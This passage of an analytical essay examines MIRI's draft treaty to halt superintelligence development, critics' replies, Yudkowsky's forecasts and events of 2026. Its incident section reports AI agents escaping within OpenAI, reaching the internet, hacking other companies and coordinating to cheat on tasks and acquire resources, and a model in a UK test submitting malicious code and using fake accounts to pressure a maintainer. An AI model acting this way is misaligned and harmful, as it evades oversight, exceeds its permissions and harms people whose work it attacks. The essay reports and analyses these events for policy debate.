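This almost meets the condition in *AGI Ruin*. The draft is meant to stop progress in algorithms and chip design, but factories could keep making AI chips as long as inspectors tracked each one. The council could cap annual production.

### How states would check and enforce it

Inspectors at declared sites could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also restrict the connections between chips, since training a model requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished one does. If inspectors still could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

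Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find any site with 10,000 or more H100s, but they expect the search to become difficult below 100. Secret research would be even harder to detect. They estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. They also propose asylum for whistleblowers. Even with these measures, a few people developing a new approach on ordinary computers might escape notice.

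The draft is weak on inspections, where the two leading states, the United States and China, distrust each other most. A party can ask for an inspection of a suspicious site within 24 hours, but the council must agree unanimously, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own spies and satellites. Scher and colleagues expect this and provide for separate American and Chinese verification programs.

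If a country broke the rules, the other parties would normally begin with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, or if there was no time for them, any party with credible evidence could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. That party would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was over. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action afterward.

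These rules would also apply to countries that never joined. Those countries could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, though they could still rent monitored computing power from members. A member could leave only after giving a year's notice and handing over or disabling its large clusters. It would then face the same threat of force.

The historical examples of enforcement that Scher and colleagues give include the cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. In each case stronger states acted against a weaker one, so the examples offer less reassurance about enforcing the agreement against China or the United States. If either broke it, the others would have to choose between risking a major war and allowing the violation.

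### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Much of the draft borrows from nuclear treaties, and the comparison is attractive because a few companies dominate the supply chain for AI chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce those processors, and two or three companies make most of the specialized memory. A secret supply chain would have to reproduce all of this. China is developing its own suppliers, which makes control harder.

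The incentives are much less favorable. A government that gives up nuclear weapons can keep its power stations, and engineers understand fairly well what separates the two. With AI, the same progress that leads toward superintelligence produces more useful and profitable systems along the way, and nobody knows where the danger begins. The success of each step therefore looks like a reason to take the next. Scher and colleagues respond by putting the limit well below the point where they expect danger. This is prudent if they are right about the risk, but it would require governments to give up visible profits to avoid an uncertain threshold.

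Nuclear treaties have also survived failures. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left the treaty and built them despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues still regard the treaty as a useful precedent, since it probably kept the number of nuclear states down. But in their view, a superintelligence agreement would have to prevent every such failure.

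### Could the same governments manage a halt?

In 2021, Yudkowsky expected governments to do nothing useful about advanced AI. MIRI now asks the same governments to agree to a halt, which would be one of the most demanding agreements in history, and the request looks hopeless if his forecast was sound.

MIRI argues that whether governments act depends on whether their leaders believe in the danger. Its 2024 communications strategy predicts that ordinary politics will reduce most legislation to useless compromises, but says that policymakers will pass and enforce strong enough laws "if and only if" they understand that misaligned superintelligence will kill everyone, including their own children. Yudkowsky made the same point in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, expresses doubt that leaders will come to believe in the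 danger, but says that stopping is not unrealistic if they do.

MIRI also does not claim that a halt is likely. When it changed course, it thought such policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but that all the alternatives it knew of were even less likely to. Spending money on persuading governments is therefore consistent with the 2021 forecast that they would fail.

The "only if" half of MIRI's claim is plausible, since no government would make these sacrifices for a danger it did not believe in. The "if" half is much harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky's earlier arguments. In his Covid example, knowing about the threat did not make the FDA competent. The law of continued failure suggests that knowing about the danger of AI would not make governments competent to handle it either, and none of these texts explains why extinction would be an exception. Fear for one's own children is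 a stronger motive than most, but fear alone would not help anyone find hidden chips.

One possible reply, reconstructed from the 2017 argument about smoke and fire alarms and not made by MIRI itself, is that worried officials need common knowledge before they need more competence. As part of its strategy, MIRI asks people who have kept quiet about the risk, or discussed it only with insiders, to start talking to friends and family. This is a sensible remedy for pluralistic ignorance. It would help governments decide to act, but would help them less in carrying out the decision.

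Another reconstruction is that a ban needs less skill than the alternatives. Officials would only have to judge whether someone was training a large model, not whether a particular superintelligence was safe. The draft partly supports this because it requires chips that inspectors can't verify to be switched off, so some kinds of incompetence would stop too much work instead of too little. But officials would also have to revise the limits, approve training methods and decide which research is dangerous, and Yudkowsky expects governments to get those sorts of judgment wrong.

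Scher and colleagues want governments to act before AI can automate AI research. After that, running existing models could produce better ones, so inspectors would have to monitor what AI systems were doing as well as how developers trained new ones. They propose introducing the agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building, because arms control has usually developed that way. A slow takeoff would leave time for these stages, but a fast one would require governments to agree before any unmistakable warning, which the 2017 essay said they would not do.

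### Objections to a halt

Governments could instead wait and stop once AI becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably tell in advance when that will be, and that every year of delay adds chips for inspectors to find. Delay might also give governments time to build secret facilities. The reply is convincing about the drawbacks of waiting, but it does not show that governments will accept the drawbacks of acting early.

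Some researchers think a short pause would be enough, because AI systems could do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if developers were far more careful than they are now, but they doubt that anyone should rely on it. Early systems may not be able to solve the problem, stronger ones may be too dangerous to use, and people would need good reasons to trust research from systems that might themselves be misaligned. They want an agreement that could last decades if the problem turns out to be hard. They do not claim to show that a pause must last that long, and they acknowledge that even five years might reduce the risk substantially.

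Another worry is that an organization that tracks chips, monitors researchers and restricts what they publish could serve an authoritarian government well. Scher and colleagues concede this, but argue that the current course is worse, because a company with an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the world. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks alignment is manageable. It carries less weight within MIRI's own view that nobody is on track to align a superintelligence, so MIRI's case for accepting the risk of authoritarianism has to rest on the risk of extinction.

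Some of the book's readers went further and argued that no treaty could work, because only a world government could enforce such a ban. Scher and colleagues rely on the United States and China, rather than a world government, to pressure other countries. This might well work against smaller states, but it leaves the two leading countries to restrain each other.

Other critics fear that a halt would last too long. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably lead to a long slump and perhaps to no superintelligence ever. The author considers that worse than even a moderate risk of extinction. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, sees little risk of an extremely long halt, because people are unlikely to forget something so valuable. MIRI also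 wants superintelligence eventually, but only once people know how to build it safely. Wolajacy's argument is stronger for a slump of a decade or two than for a permanent one, since investors who have seen what AI can do would have a reason to return.

In November 2026, people who broadly favor an agreement disagreed about what companies should do without one. The writer Scott Alexander's first choice, as quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), is a mutual pause that includes governments. He argued against campaigning mainly for companies to stop on their own, and defended a fallback in which the more careful companies race ahead and use their lead for safety work. Vitalik Buterin objected in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to the usual case for racing. Mowshowitz replied in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that people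 building something that might kill everyone should normally stop. Irving, in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), defended a pause that ends if competitors do not join it.

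## What critics accept and dispute, and how the forecasts have fared

Two weeks after Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* in June 2022, Paul Christiano answered it in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". Christiano had led alignment work at OpenAI and was the best-known defender of a slow takeoff. His essay is the fullest reply from the slow-takeoff side, and in it he concedes a great deal about institutions.

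### What Christiano granted and what he disputed

Christiano accepted that there might be no fire alarm. He thought that catastrophically dangerous systems might exist soon, and that people would probably not agree on this until such systems already posed a serious risk every year. He saw a good chance that the world would respond in a totally unproductive way even if everyone agreed on the risk, and Covid had further lowered his confidence in its response. He called it wishful thinking to answer a story of doom by saying that people wouldn't let it happen.

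One of Christiano's reasons was that companies would be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment. Engineers usually solve a problem because their products fail until they do, but he expected that the market would not force companies to solve alignment until too late. This argument doesn't depend on incompetence or a sudden jump in ability.

Someone can therefore expect a slow takeoff and still be pessimistic about institutions. Christiano's greater hope came largely from research. He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he accused Yudkowsky of confusing this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano argued that researchers can study small-scale alignment failures and see which remedies work. If he is right, governments would face a partly solved problem, and mediocre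 ones might cope with it.

He also rejected the idea that somebody must perform a pivotal act. He argued that well-behaved AI systems could gradually lower the risk by doing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and taking up the opportunities that a misaligned system would otherwise use to grow.

Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky most sharply about politics. He argued that a lab powerful enough to stop every other AI project could also dictate a new world order, so governments would rightly treat it as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky underestimated how forcefully they would react. Preferring such a plan to ordinary policy would take extreme confidence about how governments work, and he didn't think Yudkowsky knew enough to have it. He accepted that strict limits on AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but put their chances well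 above the odds Yudkowsky gave humanity of surviving. MIRI moved toward this view a year later, when it began asking governments to halt AI development.

Christiano has since become much more alarmed. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated a 4% risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control within a year and 15% within three years. He said these numbers did not come from a precise model. He thought AI might fully automate AI research within several months to several years, and that the following six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the previous decade. He wrote that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would require domestic and international coordination.

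By November his one-year figure was higher. In Patel's (2026) interview, *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He also doubted that risk assessment and governance were mature enough to detect when things started to go wrong. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he cited hundreds of new mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

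Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, and he thinks that would take at least months. Otherwise, if a lab slowed down for safety, a rival might steal its methods and race ahead. He admits that few people share this view, but thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world a decade ago, apart from the timing.

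### Scoring the forecasts

Yudkowsky hedged most of his forecasts. In 2017 he wrote that people would "probably" stay in the same state of knowledge "until very near the end". He attached similar caveats to his 2021 forecasts about governments. The table compares the forecasts with events up to early December 2026.

| Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|
| 2017: no agreed sign of AGI ten, five or two years ahead | Holding, but nobody can score it fully until AGI's date is known |
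| 2017: any public panic will be badly reasoned and about minor dangers | Largely wrong about September 2026 |
| 2021: governments do little, with at most a talk between cabinet officials of two countries | Close for the United States and China, too low overall |
| 2021: realistic chatbots as the only warning (Soares's summary) | Wrong |
| 2021: no visible effect on GDP before AGI | Mostly holding, still open |
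| 2021: AGI before commercial self-driving cars | Wrong, though Yudkowsky later softened it |

If AGI arrives by the end of 2028, the first forecast will have been right at all three distances, because people clearly don't agree now. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports that in November the AI Futures Project, a group that studies AI timelines, forecast that an AI able to match a lab's researchers would arrive in 2027. Bryson (2026), in *AI will not "launch" again*, denied in September that anything of the kind would happen within six months, and argued that war, climate and inequality are the real emergencies. If AGI takes ten more years, people could still agree well before it arrives, and the forecast could fail.

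Forecasters' record supports part of Yudkowsky's explanation. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. This fits the claim that people far from the frontier misjudge how close a technology is. But company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Anyone who expected what they promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have done well, so the warning was available to people willing to trust a source with a stake in AI.

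The forecast about panic fits the first wave of alarm better than the second. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei complains that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent and called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in discrediting such calls. The public then lost interest, as the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* describes. But the second wave, in September 2026, was about losing control of AI, the danger Yudkowsky had been warning of, and some of the best-informed people in the industry led it.

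Whether AI has affected GDP depends on what counts as an effect. Companies now build enough data centers to affect American GDP growth. But Yudkowsky was talking about people using AI to produce much more, and growth in world output has not visibly sped up. Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff requires world output to double over four years, which would mean growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% or so. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and doubled output within a year, the takeoff would be fast by that definition. Yudkowsky predicted something close to this in 2021, and Christiano now thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence will arrive by 2027.

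Yudkowsky's remark about cars has fared badly. Waymo had already opened a small driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, so he presumably meant something larger, but the company has since expanded to several big cities. He was also wrong to expect that realistic chatbots would be the only warning. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and by 2026 there were much more direct warnings.

### The incidents and the alarm of 2026

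In September 2026, a year after their book came out, Yudkowsky and Soares, with Sabien, reviewed events since then in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They report that AI agents broke loose within OpenAI in May and reached the internet, then in July hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents had coordinated in large groups to cheat on tasks and acquire resources.

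The timing of the disclosures matters too, because Yudkowsky had warned in 2017 that the people inside a leading project might know much more than everyone else. Here the gap lasted a couple of months and then closed, at least in part. OpenAI acknowledged the hacking only in late July, and the reviewers thought it was not quite candid. In August outsiders learned that things had been much worse than the first announcements implied. According to *AI 185 preference cascade*, one of Mowshowitz's weekly reviews, OpenAI had also decided not to disclose an earlier incident that changes how people should interpret the sequence of events.

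A government test also went wrong in July, as the UK AI Security Institute describes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. The model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off, so the incident is weaker evidence about models in ordinary use, but it still shows that a model can attack real people's work while its evaluators think they are running a test.

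Public alarm peaked in September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His post had 169 million views within a week, according to Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026). Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI called on the industry to slow its most advanced work.

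Mowshowitz's title refers to people who have been hiding an opinion speaking up in quick succession once they discover that others share it. The shift came after several partial signs, some from insiders who risked their reputations, so it fits Grace's gradual account better than Yudkowsky's single alarm.

Many people still dismissed the alarm. When Wennerberg asked at a book event why critics of data centers and people worried about extinction have so little to do with each other, the audience laughed. Paris Marx, the technology critic who was the author at that event, has called the apocalyptic scenarios a science-fiction storyline that helps companies exaggerate their products. The political scientist Ian Bremmer mocked Coxon for reaching such a definite conclusion after six weeks in the job, although Coxon had described three years of research at the two companies. Steven Pinker also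 objected to talk of doom. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) distinguishes such talk from AI safety, and a person can make that distinction and still want better safeguards.

### What governments did

The first official reactions were quick. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that by 23 July members of Congress had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities halt AI models. Six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes two letters sent to OpenAI on the same day, one from leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee summoning Altman to a briefing and one from fifteen Republican state attorneys general telling the company to preserve its data. A week after the Reuters report, advocacy groups including Americans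 for Responsible Innovation urged the administration to act "before a warning shot becomes a preventable disaster" in their *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (2026).

These responses were inquiries and proposals. The binding rules on frontier developers in the United States come from the states:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and requires incident reports within 15 days.
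- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says it covers developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident. A first violation can cost up to $1 million.
- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, from 2028.

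None of these laws began as a response to the summer's incidents, and neither did the European Union's AI Act, which also requires developers of the most capable models to manage serious risks. The state laws mainly make companies disclose what they are doing and, in Illinois, let auditors check it. A company can obey all three and still train a far more capable model. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects to starting with transparency and using what it reveals to write stricter rules, because Amodei himself expects powerful AI within one or two years. The Illinois audits could also come too late, since Christiano thinks superintelligence could arrive within a year, which would be before the first audit.

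Countries have so far only held talks and made proposals. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and discussed risks that included rogue AI agents. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports the meeting and an American plan to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents. The meeting is almost exactly the one Yudkowsky imagined in 2021, and the warning system would resemble the nuclear hotline, which he gave as the upper bound on cooperation. But President Trump has called the warnings of AI doom a hoax, and said in late September that he did not want an AI safety deal with China.

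Other governments made stronger statements. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

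On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) proposes a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. Britain will pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027. The G20 may be a difficult place to start because, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), the United States had secured an agreement there on light-touch AI regulation by September.

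A critic of the 2017 essay can point out that all these officials now discuss loss of control in public. Yudkowsky had expected that people would never be able to call AGI imminent without fear of looking foolish, but a prime minister, a Treasury Secretary and the heads of leading AI companies have come close to doing so. *Today might be my last birthday* describes a change of view, from thinking governments too irrational to intervene to believing that some people in them will listen to scientists.

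A defender can reply that the signs are still in dispute and that no binding international limit on AI development exists. The responses since July also suggest a different obstacle from the one in the smoke-filled room. Axios describes lab leaders who feel unable to slow down safely on their own and want governments or rivals to impose restraint. When an interviewer raised executives' calls for regulation, Bessent answered, "Well, then they should slow down." Each side knows the other is worried, so the obstacle is no longer pluralistic ignorance. Each would rather somebody else bore the burden of stopping, and common knowledge of the danger does not remove that preference.

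### Whether incidents move policy

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, had argued a year before the incidents that people should not count on such events. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) says that a disaster becomes a warning shot only for people who already have some idea of what it would mean, recognize it quickly and know what to do next. She imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. Hospitals would first report separate causes, such as a power cut or a faulty update. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

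A comment under Elmore's post quotes the writer Gwern as saying that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People can disagree about whether the same event is a warning or a minor bug that is easy to patch. This is Yudkowsky's point about arguable smoke, but Elmore draws the more practical conclusion that campaigners should teach people in advance what such an event would mean, roughly as schools do with fire drills.

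The events of 2026 fit Elmore's argument fairly well. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes reading Yudkowsky's list of lethalities in 2022, finding it intellectually convincing and doing little about it. The summer's incidents made the risk feel real, but to someone who already knew the argument. Elmore's requirement of a clear next step also helps explain the resistance in September. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon never said what people were supposed to do, and Bessent objected to "alarmism without solutions".

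Some insiders did ask the US government for help. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduced a statement that calls for US support for an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But the tools still have to be developed, so a frightened official could not simply use them. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* observes that when a crisis makes new policy possible, the policies adopted are often those that are ready and look easy.

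Encryption provides a recent comparison. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that around the start of December 2026 US security agencies and eight large companies, including Apple, Google and OpenAI, urged a rapid move to encryption that resists quantum computers. They were responding to new discoveries about cryptography, some made by AI. Replacement standards had existed since 2024, and adopting them, unlike halting AI development, does not give a company's rivals an advantage. MIRI's draft agreement is an attempt to have terms for a halt ready in the same way, and if Elmore is right, it was worth writing before any government was willing to sign it.
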